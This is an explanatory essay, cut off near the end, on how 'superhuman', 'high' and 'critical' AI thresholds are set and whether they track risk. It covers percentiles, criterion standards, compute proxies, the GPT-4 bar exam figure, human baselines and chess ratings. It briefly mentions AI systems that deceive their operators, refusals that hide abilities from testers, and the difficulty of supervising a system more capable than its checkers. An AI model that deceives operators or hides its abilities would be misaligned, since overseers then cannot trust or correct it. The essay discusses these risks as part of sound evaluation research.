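# Where "superhuman" and "critical" AI thresholds come from, and whether they track risk

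## What a cutoff is made of

A cutoff is a point on a scale at which a label or a required action changes. AI developers and testers use cutoffs to say when a system is "superhuman" or when one of its abilities is "high" or "critical". On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a series of cutoffs in *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman. It argues for limits on how capable "superintelligence" becomes relative to people, and would have developers prove their safeguards before passing each limit, but it gives no numbers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that it also doesn't say who would check compliance or what would follow a breach. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called it "a fancy (though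 thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is harsh for something OpenAI offered as a starting point, but even cutoffs with numbers raise the questions of how to decide where the line goes and whether the danger changes when a system crosses it.

### Five choices

Anyone setting a cutoff has to choose what to measure, which scale to use, which reference group (people, systems or tools) to compare against, where to draw the line, and what happens when a system crosses it. Changing any of these choices can change the verdict on a model even if its abilities stay the same.

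Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes several things a developer might measure if it worries that a model will help an amateur make a biological weapon. It can test the model on biology benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, and check whether it scores consistently lower than an older model already judged safe enough to release. It can ask specialists which skill holds amateurs back, such as hands-on laboratory work, and test whether the model makes up for the lack of it. Or it can have amateurs work through a simulation of the attack's core steps, with and without the model, and compare how often they succeed. The increase in their chance of success from using the model is called uplift. All of these tests yield a number, but a benchmark score measures what the model knows, while uplift measures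 how much it helps a person succeed. Benchmarks are also much quicker to run, which is one reason developers rely on them.

A developer can also measure something that isn't tied to a particular danger. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes that companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and the company's proposal for limits relies on the same measure.

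A cutoff also depends on the scale used. A percentage of correct answers has a ceiling, so once several models answer nearly every question correctly, the test no longer distinguishes them. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to move to harder tests when that happens, but a cutoff set on the old test does not automatically apply to the new one.

Ranks have a different weakness, which is that they don't show how far apart scores are. A percentile, for example, is only the share of a reference group that scores below a given score. Distance can be measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared difference between each score and the group's mean. In a bell-shaped distribution, scores one, two and three standard deviations above the mean sit at about the 84th, 98th and 99.9th percentiles. Equal gains above the mean therefore add fewer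 and fewer percentile points. A system that beats everyone in the group has 100 per cent of them below it, whether it wins narrowly or by an enormous margin.

People have to choose where to put a cutoff on a scale, and they can choose more than one. According to the testing glossary from the National Academies Press, examiners sometimes use two or more cut scores to create three or more categories. AI companies do the same when they separate "high" from "critical". Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) judged in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the companies had chosen their cutoffs "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification".

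The consequences of crossing a cutoff matter as much as where it is set. A glossary from Ohio University defines a cut score as a point on a score scale at or above which people report, interpret or act on scores differently from those below. Calling a system "superhuman" changes how people describe it and may change nothing else, whereas a safety framework commits a company to act. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some frameworks list the safeguards a model must have once it reaches a given ability, and others require a second assessment of the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place. A wrong label does little harm, but wrongly withholding a model does considerable harm to its developer and users, and wrongly releasing one may harm strangers far more.

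### Rank among others, or a fixed standard

A cutoff does not have to use a reference group. It is norm-referenced when it is set by standing within such a group, and criterion-referenced when it depends on what the test-taker can do, regardless of how many others can do it. A driving test is criterion-referenced because the examiner judges only whether the candidate can drive. A prize for the top tenth of a class is norm-referenced. *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (Dziuban and Vickery, 1973) distinguishes a person's status against a previously established standard from their performance against that of others on the same test.

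A model can meet a cutoff based on people's scores and still miss one based on what a task requires. Suppose a model correctly answers 70 of 100 questions about faults in laboratory procedures. Ten biology students take the same test. Nine score below 70 and the tenth scores 75, which puts the model at the 90th percentile. If the cutoff is "at or above the 90th percentile of biology students", the model has crossed it. But if specialists examine the questions and conclude that a person needs 80 correct answers to run the procedures without supervision, the model falls ten short of that cutoff.

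If the students are replaced with ten working specialists, only two of whom score below 70, the model drops from the 90th percentile to the 20th even though its answers are the same. Its result against the 80-point standard doesn't change. A percentile is therefore almost meaningless without a description of the comparison group.

The distinction grew out of a practical problem in testing bomber crews. During the Second World War, Robert Glaser, the psychologist whose 1963 article launched criterion-referenced testing, tested trainees by the accepted method of comparing them with one another. *Criterion-Referenced Measurement*, published by the educators' association ASCD, recounts how he came to doubt that this made sense where teaching had succeeded. Someone ranks last even when every trainee has learned the job, so rank alone doesn't show whether a trainee is competent. The best of a badly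 trained group may likewise be unfit to fly.

"Superhuman" is norm-referenced on its face, and so is a limit on how capable AI becomes "relative to people". Such a limit changes as human abilities change. OpenAI openly accepts this, since by Constantin's account its limits could loosen when human abilities grow or safety methods improve. The ability to help someone with a basic technical background build and use a biological weapon is criterion-referenced, and it is no less dangerous when many models or experts have it.

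In practice developers mix the two. When a company concludes that its new model cannot give such help because it scores below last year's model on biology benchmarks, it is using a rank to judge whether the model meets a standard. The inference is sound only if last year's model fell short of the standard and the benchmarks track the ability in question.

### Capability, risk and the things that stand in for them

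In 2024, sixteen companies promised in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". They could define those thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or other factors. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that these types of threshold have different uses, and that companies had mostly defined theirs by capabilities.

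A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, or of probability of harm, that someone has judged intolerable. Older industries have numerical thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest a form of threshold in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use the system to cause a stated amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points.

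Both the likelihood and the severity in such a statement matter. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, which Anterola and colleagues summarise as risks of contributing materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars in damage. This definition sets a severity but not how probable such an event has to be before it is intolerable.

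A capability threshold is a described or measured ability that triggers safeguards once a model reaches it. It concerns only the model, but risk also depends on how many people want to do harm, how competent they are, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society has prepared. If two companies had equally capable models, but one served only a few vetted customers and the other let anyone download and modify its model, the two models would pose different risks despite reaching the same capability thresholds. People still confuse capability thresholds with risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues observe, for example, that OpenAI's 2023 framework called its own capability thresholds "risk thresholds", although it defined them without reference to likelihood or severity.

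A proxy is a quantity that people measure because it is convenient and because they expect it to rise and fall with what they care about. The best known is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two main cases. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk, and the US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set reporting duties at 10<sup>26</sup>. The great advantage of compute is that developers can forecast it before training starts, but it is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

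A proxy can also drift away from the capability it stands for. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, meaning they predicted text equally well, scores on a general capability index rose over time at about half the pace of the best open-weight models (52 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75), mainly because developers had improved the later stages of training. A cutoff based on perplexity would therefore have missed increasingly capable models. Ivanov is unsure that the figure applies to the leading closed models, but other proxies can drift in the same way.

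Nobody can yet estimate AI risk well enough to use risk thresholds directly. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says a risk threshold should be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to agree on whether a model has crossed it, and current risk estimates are unlikely to meet that standard. Koessler and colleagues propose deciding how much risk is tolerable, identifying the capabilities that would push risk past that level, and using those capabilities to trigger safeguards, with compute as a first filter for models that need a closer look. This approach is sensible, but each capability threshold is only as good as the reasoning that connects it to harm.

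### False alarms and misses

A test score is an imperfect sign of danger, so any cutoff will misclassify some models. A false alarm is a model above the cutoff that would have done no serious harm, and a miss is a dangerous model below it. In an invented example, 100 models take a test, and 20 of them would give attackers serious help if released without extra safeguards.

| Line set at | Dangerous, above the line (caught) | Dangerous, below the line (misses) | Harmless, above the line (false alarms) | Harmless, below the line |
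|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 points | 19 | 1 | 32 | 48 |
| 70 points | 16 | 4 | 14 | 66 |
| 80 points | 10 | 10 | 4 | 76 |

Lowering the cutoff from 70 to 60 catches three more of the dangerous models but adds 18 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than six times as harmful as a false alarm. Raising it from 70 to 80 avoids ten false alarms but misses six more of the dangerous models, which is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 1.7 times as harmful as a false alarm. A cutoff of 80 produces the fewest mistakes, 14 compared with 18 at 70 and 33 at 60, but it misses half of the dangerous models. The test alone cannot determine the best cutoff, which depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and who is harmed.

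Missed dangers and false alarms both have familiar causes in AI testing. A model that refuses a question on safety grounds can look like one that does not know the answer, and the Frontier Model Forum warns testers to tell the two apart. If they don't, the score will be too low, and an attacker who gets around the refusals will be able to use an ability that the test missed. False alarms can come from the way companies reason about threats. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. This makes thresholds too strict, because attackers may never get access to the model, or defences may improve in time.

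A better test reduces both false alarms and missed dangerous models, which moving the cutoff cannot do. Testing in stages also helps. A developer can set a strict cutoff on a quick early test, accept many false alarms, and then use a slower, more realistic test to clear the harmless models.

Real developers have no "dangerous" column to check their results against. If a company adds safeguards to a flagged model and no harm follows, it can't tell whether the safeguards worked or the model was never dangerous. The table also assumes that models are either dangerous or safe, when danger may rise gradually along the whole scale. How an AI cutoff was justified is therefore a separate question from whether harm changes there. Experts may choose a number carefully even though harm rises evenly around it, while a number picked because it was round may happen to fall exactly where amateurs begin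 to succeed.

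## "Superhuman" as a rank among people

The best-known attempt to put numbers on "superhuman" is Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), also titled *Position*. "Levels of AGI" measures progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. It grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can handle. On the performance scale, an "emerging" system matches or somewhat outperforms an unskilled person. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th, and an "exceptional" system (originally "virtuoso") the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms 100 per cent of humans.

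### Why 50, 90 and 99?

Morris and colleagues give no reason for these percentiles. They wanted levels because the standard levels of driving automation had given engineers and policymakers a common vocabulary, and they wanted one for AGI. They also think "competent" best fits most earlier definitions of AGI, which is some justification for a line at the middle. But they don't explain why "expert" starts at the 90th percentile instead of the 85th or the 95th. Round numbers are fine for a vocabulary, but they need more support once people attach dangers to them. Morris and colleagues tentatively do so, linking "expert" AGI to job losses and the levels above it to extreme risks, such as a system that deceives its operators. They also say that a fuller analysis of the risks at each level is still needed.

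The choice of reference group can matter more than the choice of percentile. Morris and colleagues define "skilled adults" as adults who have the relevant skill, so for writing English they count only people who are literate and fluent in English. Suppose one adult in 1,000 has learned some specialised skill, and everyone else is worse at it. The median member of that group is then at the 99.95th percentile of all adults. A system rated "competent" at this skill therefore outperforms a larger share of adults than one rated "exceptional" at something nearly everyone can do.

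Morris and colleagues don't always use their own reference group. They rate DALL-E 2, an image generator released in 2022, as "expert" because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but their definition requires an "expert" system to beat nine in ten people who can draw.

"Levels of AGI" does not propose a test. To be rated at a given level, a general system must reach it on "most" cognitive tasks, but the paper doesn't specify which tasks count or what share is enough, and it describes its ratings of existing systems as approximate.

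### Other choices of whom to beat

Two later papers from Google DeepMind compare AI with different groups of people, although Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe co-authored all three papers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI by the median human's performance on most cognitive tasks and equates this with the "competent" level. That level differs somewhat because it is based on the median skilled person, and the median person is much worse at anything that takes training. The paper sets a far higher bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI), which must outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything.

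*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing AI systems on ten mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning, and reporting the percentage of people each system outperforms on each faculty. The comparison group would be a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. The stated reason for this choice is that real work draws on knowledge and abilities that people develop fully only in adulthood and usually sharpen through schooling.

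*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the "well-educated adult" differently, to help decide which tasks to include in its test. It divides human cognition into ten abilities, worth ten points each, and awards points for passing tasks adapted from psychological tests. A system's score is the share of the tasks it can do, so the definition is closer to a criterion-referenced standard than to a rank. Hendrycks and colleagues say explicitly that they don't mean the combined knowledge of all well-educated adults, which no individual has.

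Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, replaces the percentile with a statistical margin. Among other conditions, a superintelligent system must beat teams of human experts in every family of tasks by a set number of standard errors, for example two. The margin is

*m* = (*a* − *h*) / (*s* / √*n*)

where *a* and *h* are the average scores of the system and the experts, *s* is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences between them, and *n* is the number of tasks. Suppose the system leads by one point out of 100 on average and *s* is ten points. With 25 tasks the standard error is two points, the margin is 0.5, and the system fails. With 400 tasks the standard error is half a point, the margin is two, and the system passes with the same one-point lead. The formula measures how confident a tester can be that the system is ahead, which is useful,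 but it does not measure how far ahead the system is. Given enough tasks, any consistent lead will pass.

### The best of how many people?

"Better than all humans" sounds like the firmest of these lines, but its height depends on how many humans there are to beat. Assume that ability at some task follows a bell curve. The score that only one person in *n* exceeds lies *z* standard deviations above the mean, where

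1 − Φ(*z*) = 1/*n*

and Φ(*z*) is the share of the curve below *z*. For 100 people *z* is about 2.3. It is about 4.8 for a million people and 6.3 for eight billion. On a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, which is how most IQ tests report results, those are scores of about 135, 171 and 195. A system that scored 160 would very probably beat everyone in a random sample of 100, and a tester might announce that it was superhuman. About 30 people in every million would still beat it, or a quarter of a million people worldwide.

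The threshold for "superhuman" rises slowly once the comparison group is large, so growth in the world's population barely changes it. Whether the group is the few people a tester can recruit or the whole species matters much more.

The best score in a small sample also depends partly on luck. If testers drew many samples of 100 people from the same population, the top score would fall between 1.9 and 3.3 standard deviations above the mean in nine samples out of ten. Two laboratories could therefore follow the same procedure and set thresholds a standard deviation apart. Burnell and colleagues say they could require a system to match the best person in the sample, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The strongest profile they describe is the 99th percentile in every faculty, and even there they warn that a practical sample is unlikely to contain the full range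 of human ability.

This assumes that abilities follow a bell curve, which nobody has checked at the one-in-a-billion level. Real abilities may produce more outliers than the curve predicts, which would raise the threshold further. Some tests also have a maximum score. If one person reaches it, no system can outperform everyone, however good it is.

People also improve, especially when they have better tools. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans in a comparison may use them, but point out that it would be uninformative to compare a self-driving car with a driver who has no modern safety aids. Genewein and colleagues argue that people allowed to use any technology could match any system by building a superintelligence and handing it the task. They therefore limit the humans to the tools and knowledge of 2010. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated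 experts who work on one problem for ten years, and it should be perhaps ten times faster. This keeps the threshold fixed, but nobody can run the comparison, so whether a system has crossed the threshold will be a matter of judgement.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-documented case of a disputed rank dates from March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) stated that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test US law graduates take to qualify as lawyers, with a score in the top 10 per cent of test takers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10 per cent. The case shows how far a model's rank can move while its score stays the same.

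In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to find out where the figure came from. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles for it, and OpenAI's report cited no source. In a footnote to a draft paper, the researchers who ran the simulated exam had mentioned a chart from "a recent exam administration". Martínez found a chart that fits, from the February 2019 sitting in Illinois. It puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile, and GPT-4 had scored 298. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and repeat candidates score much lower than first-timers. Martínez therefore ranked GPT-4's score against other groups of test-takers.

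| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, mostly repeaters | 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows involve some estimation. No public figures show how widely first-timers' scores vary, so Martínez assumed a bell curve with a mean of 287.6 and worked out its spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate. The most common pass mark among the states that use the exam is 270. On this curve, roughly 30 of every 100 first-timers score below 270 and another 32 score between 270 and 298. GPT-4 is ahead of 62 of the 100. Take away the 30 who failed and it is ahead of 32 out of 70, or about 45 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives 48.)

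The original researchers rejected this conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. The estimates for first-time test takers depend on the assumed curve and could be off by several points, but the drop from the 90th percentile to the 68th does not depend on it, because that drop comes from reading the July chart instead of the February one.

Which of the four groups is the right comparison depends on the claim. "Top 10 per cent of test takers" may have been accurate for one February sitting, but many readers took it as a comparison with lawyers. Martínez told the New York State Bar Association that the most accurate comparison would be with first-timers or, for a claim about lawyers, with those who passed. The pass doesn't depend on the comparison group, since 298 is above 270, but it does depend on the score being right. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result but found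 several problems with how the researchers had graded the essays.

### Who stands in for humanity

Bar candidates are numerous and have strong reason to try hard, but in many AI tests the "human" score comes from a few people whom the developers paid to answer some of the questions. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines how such scores arose in tests of language understanding. One of its main examples is SuperGLUE, a set of ten tasks. The best systems of the time outscored people on six of them.

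The systems answered every question, but on almost all the tasks people answered only a sample. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, people answered 100 questions, or 3 per cent of the test. They scored 89.0 per cent, and the best of the leading systems scored 92.4. With only 100 questions, the human score has a standard error of about three points, so the system's 3.4-point lead could easily be chance.

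Many of the people were workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and the rate for one task is unknown. Benchmark papers often omitted the number of participants and their backgrounds. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay reduced some of the human scores, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

The method of combining answers varied too. The researchers who created one of the tasks averaged individual scores, while for most of the others the human score came from the majority vote of several people. The difference can be large. If five people are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 94 per cent of the time. A system that scored 90 would be superhuman against the individuals and subhuman against the group. (Real workers tend to stumble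 over the same questions, so the gain is usually smaller.)

Some of the official answers were also wrong. One passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is yes. Anyone who correctly answered no was marked wrong.

Reporting has not improved much, at least for tests that ask questions about images. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduced such tests. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit. Kang and colleagues say that readers therefore can't tell whether the original studies were careful.

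They then measured how much the missing details matter. They gave 960 questions from ten of these tests to 120 people and 20 models, reducing each question to a choice between two answers. When people saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question, they got 67 per cent right, and 13 of the models beat them. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81 per cent right, and only six models beat them. Whether the other seven models counted as superhuman therefore depended on how people were shown the questions, which almost none of the 101 reports had recorded. Even with unlimited time, people got only 61 per cent right on a test that involves finding small objects in large images, where the published human score was 99 per cent, perhaps because they could not zoom in.

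Burnell and colleagues recommend having a large sample of people do the same tasks as the system, with the same instructions and tools. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological ability, developers should report the human results and any difference between the human and model versions of the test. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why and offer another point of comparison, such as scores from earlier models or expert opinion on what a score means.

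### Ahead at one task, behind at the next

Even a well-measured rank applies only to the task that people and systems performed. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* argues that there is no single "human level", because people differ enormously at any given kind of mental work and because ability has many dimensions. An AI system could be far above most people on some dimensions and well below them on others.

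On one exam, GPT-4 ranked at the 69th percentile of passing candidates on multiple-choice questions but at the 15th on essays. Hendrycks and colleagues found a sharper contrast in GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025. It earned all ten points for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and retain it. Its total score, 57 out of 100, does not reveal this uneven profile, which no well-educated adult has. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, each of the 20 models correctly answered at least 32 questions that most people got wrong, even though 14 of the models scored no better than people overall.

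Beating every person at one narrow task is not unusual for a machine. A pocket calculator does it at long division, yet Morris and colleagues classify calculator software as "no AI". They do count AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes, as superhuman within its single task. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks by the time it reaches the human median on the rest. A developer who calls a model superhuman therefore has to name the task, and readers can't assume that the model will do well at similar tasks.

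Burnell and colleagues deal with unevenness by reporting ten ranks instead of one average, but a set of ranks can also mislead. Far fewer than half of people are above the median in all ten faculties, so a system just above the median in all ten is less ordinary than it sounds. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. The real share is higher because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. A system at the 99th percentile in every faculty could still lose to as many as one person in ten at something, because each faculty has its own top 1 per cent and these need not be the same people.

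### What ranks are good for

Ranks do have the advantage of being easy to understand. Most people don't know whether 45 per cent is a good score on a virology test, but they can grasp that a model outscored most of the expert virologists who took it.

A rank can also stay comparable when the test changes. Suppose a model scores 92 on an old exam and 55 on a harder replacement. If it beats 90 per cent of the same group of specialists on both, its rank hasn't changed, even though its score fell. This helps when a test becomes too easy for models, but it works only if testers recruit comparable people each time, and most problems with human baselines come from failing to do so.

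For some purposes, the comparison with people is what matters. An employer deciding whether to replace staff wants to know how a system compares with them. Someone who has to check an AI system's work needs to know whether they would notice a mistake or a deception, which depends partly on how their ability compares with the system's. OpenAI's proposal to limit AI relative to people makes most sense as a concern about this kind of checking. The comparison would then be with the people who do the checking, using whatever tools they have. A system could become too capable for them to supervise long before it outperformed the best person alive.

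Chess programs overtook the best person years ago, and their steady improvement since then has not changed their rank among people at all.

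## What game ratings say about "superhuman" play

A rating can show improvement that a rank misses. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) cites estimates that put the best chess programs at about 1500 points in the mid-1960s and 3200 in 2011. Magnus Carlsen set the human record of 2882 in May 2014. Programs' ratings kept rising after programs passed the best human player because new programs could beat old ones. Capability indices for AI models are also an attempt to measure improvement that a rank would miss.

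Arpad Elo, a physicist, developed the system behind these numbers for the United States Chess Federation, which began using it in 1960. The World Chess Federation (FIDE) followed in 1970. An Elo rating is a number whose difference from an opponent's number predicts the expected result, where a win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, give the usual formula. A player who leads by *d* rating points has an expected score of

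*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. (Item response theory, a method examiners use, relates a candidate's ability to the chance of a right answer with the same curve.) After the game, the player's rating changes by

*K* × (*S* − *E*)

where *S* is the actual score and *K* controls how fast ratings move. For top players *K* is 10. If someone rated 2400 plays someone rated 2200, the favourite gains 2.4 points for a win, loses 2.6 for a draw and loses 7.6 for a defeat. Players whose ratings are too low therefore score better than the formula predicts, and gain points until the predictions fit.

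The predictions are least certain for very large leads. Elo used the normal curve, which is almost the same as the formula above for small leads but differs for large ones. In the conversion table that FIDE (2024) uses for awarding titles, an expected score of 98 per cent corresponds to a lead of 589 rating points. Jeff Sonas, a chess statistician who advises FIDE, checked 199 games in which players rated between 2600 and 2799 met opponents below 2000. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) reports that the favourites scored 192 points. Based on the table, they were expected to drop at most four points, but they dropped seven. The sample is small because such mismatches are rare.

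### Pools and drift

The formula depends only on the difference between two ratings. If FIDE added 1,000 points to everyone's rating, every prediction would stay the same. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, called the numbers attached to each skill level "entirely arbitrary". A rating of 2400 has meaning only within a pool of players connected by games against one another or against shared opponents.

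Ratings can become inflated in an isolated pool of players. In 1997 Claude Bloodgood, an American prisoner, reached second place on the US rating list with 2789 points. Howard (2026), in *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*, recounts that Bloodgood had organised many events among a few low-rated inmates and took rating points from them. A writer who looked at his games estimated his real strength at no more than 2300.

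Chess programs also play mostly against each other. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) compares an estimated rating of 3544 for the program Stockfish with Carlsen's 2856 in December 2021. Taken literally, the 688-point gap means that Carlsen would score about two points in 100 games. But *Giraffe* (2015), a paper on a self-taught chess program, warns that computers and FIDE-rated players have played too few games against each other to link their rating scales accurately. Stockfish is clearly stronger, but the size of the gap is a rough guess.

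Even within one pool, the same rating can come to represent a different level of play over time. Suppose a child enters at 1400 and retires decades later at 2000. The extra 600 points came from opponents, whose ratings fell even though they may be playing as well as ever. Elo warned that this process lowers everyone's rating unless the federation adds new points to the pool. In a one-off adjustment in March 2024, FIDE added up to 400 points to the ratings of some 350,000 players below 2000, according to *FIDE Adds Rating Points To More Than 300 000 Players*.

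Ratings at the top, by contrast, have risen. In the early 1970s only Bobby Fischer and Anatoly Karpov passed 2700, whereas 35 players were above it in July 2026. This is probably because the best players have become better. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) judged players by the quality of their moves instead of their results and found little or no rating inflation.

Ratings can also stay flat while everyone improves, because an improvement that everyone shares doesn't change the rating differences between players. Much stronger chess programs became freely available in late 2020, and people use such programs to study. Ben-Moshe and Genesove compared 3.7 million games from before March 2020 and after August 2021. The median rating fell only slightly, from 1951 to 1928, but the share of draws rose from about 24 to 28 per cent. Draws are more common between strong players,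 and players rated 2000 in the later period drew about as often as players rated 2144 had in the earlier one. Ben-Moshe and Genesove didn't have the moves, so better play is a plausible inference from the results and the timing.

An Elo rating is therefore norm-referenced, even though it looks like a measurement of skill. Statisticians rate the 19th-century champion Paul Morphy well over 2700 when they judge him by his results against contemporaries, but under 2500 when they judge him by his moves, according to *Should These Quantities Be Linear* (2023).

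### Why a grandmaster needs 2500

Elo divided players into classes 200 points wide, such as 2000 to 2200 for experts and candidate masters. He set 200 points equal to one standard deviation of a single player's performances, so the weakest member of a class on a good day plays about as well as the strongest on a bad one. This makes for good tournaments because nobody in a class is hopelessly outmatched. He took the 200-point width from convention, writing that both it and the 2000 reference point were already traditional.

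The grandmaster title is older than the ratings too. FIDE named its first 27 official grandmasters in 1950, in a process Elo described as subjective and to some extent political. In 1957 it introduced requirements based on scores against titled opponents. When FIDE switched to ratings, most grandmasters were rated above 2500, and most international masters, who hold the next title down, were about 100 points lower. FIDE chose its new requirements to keep the standard roughly the same.

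To become a grandmaster today, a player must have reached a rating of 2500 and achieved "norms", which are tournament results at a level of 2600 or better, covering at least 27 games in total. The figure for norms is higher because luck can lift a player's results above their true level. Elo estimated that a player with a true level of 2500 who played four tournaments a year would probably have two or three results above 2600 within five years. The title is for life, so a grandmaster may no longer play at that level.

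These thresholds help organisers arrange even contests and give players something to aim for. They also carry prestige. When FIDE opened some faster events to players seeking titles, it let only one norm from those events count towards a title, explaining that this would preserve the value of titles. The thresholds can serve all these purposes without any jump in ability at 2500. Howard suspects that becoming a grandmaster takes much more natural talent than becoming an international master, but he says the question needs more research. Even a real difference between the two groups wouldn't mean that ability jumps at a particular rating.

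Competitive programming has borrowed the idea. Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests, colours competitors' names by rating and calls those who reach 2400 grandmasters. The rating bands sort people into divisions and give them a visible reward for improving. Codeforces and chess grandmasters have similar ratings, but the ratings can't be compared because they come from separate pools of players.

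A threshold can treat players of nearly equal ability very differently. FIDE used to count any rating gap above 400 points as exactly 400, so a favourite could always gain something by winning. In October 2025 it ended this rule for players rated 2650 and above, about 70 people, to stop them collecting points from amateurs. Its chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, said FIDE chose 2650 because players at that level rarely meet weak opponents, while grandmasters below it mostly play in large open tournaments. A grandmaster who plays 13 games against very weak opponents typically scores 12.5. Sonas calculated that a player just below 2650 gains about five rating points from that result, while a player just above it loses five.

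### How programs earned the word

No chess rating marks where "superhuman" play begins. In *Political economy of superhuman AI*, Ismail (2022) argues that calling a machine superhuman always involves some human judgement, and notes that even in chess people did not always agree on this. They mostly relied on matches, some of which were weak evidence.

In 1997 IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. When two equal players draw three of six games, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning the match, so Deep Blue's victory was almost no statistical evidence that it was the stronger player. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the leading Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. A player only as strong as Lee would do at least that well about 19 per cent of the time.

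Longer matches give stronger evidence of a difference in skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) cites ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. If the sides had been equal, the chance of this would have been about one in a million. The result also puts a lower bound on the program's lead. If its true chance of winning each game is *p*, its chance of winning all 20 is *p*<sup>20</sup>, which is below 5 per cent when *p* is less than 0.86. A winning chance of 0.86 corresponds to a lead of about 315 Elo points, so a tester can be fairly confident that ELF OpenGo was at least that far ahead of these four players, assuming the games were independent.

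It takes far more play to tell who is better at poker, because a weak player with good cards can beat a strong one. In 2017 four professionals played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit poker against a program called Libratus. The organisers dealt each hand in two rooms, swapping the human's and the program's cards in the second, which removed much of the luck. Libratus won by about 0.15 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), which is a small edge but a convincing one over so many hands.

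Testers often establish a program's strength indirectly. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues began their work, had beaten ELF OpenGo, which had beaten professionals, and later versions of KataGo were stronger. This reasoning assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will beat C. Elo ratings depend on the same assumption because they give each player a single number.

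### Losing to a weak player

Wang and colleagues showed that the assumption can fail badly. They trained an adversary program by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query the copy to see how it would respond in any position, but otherwise played under the normal rules.

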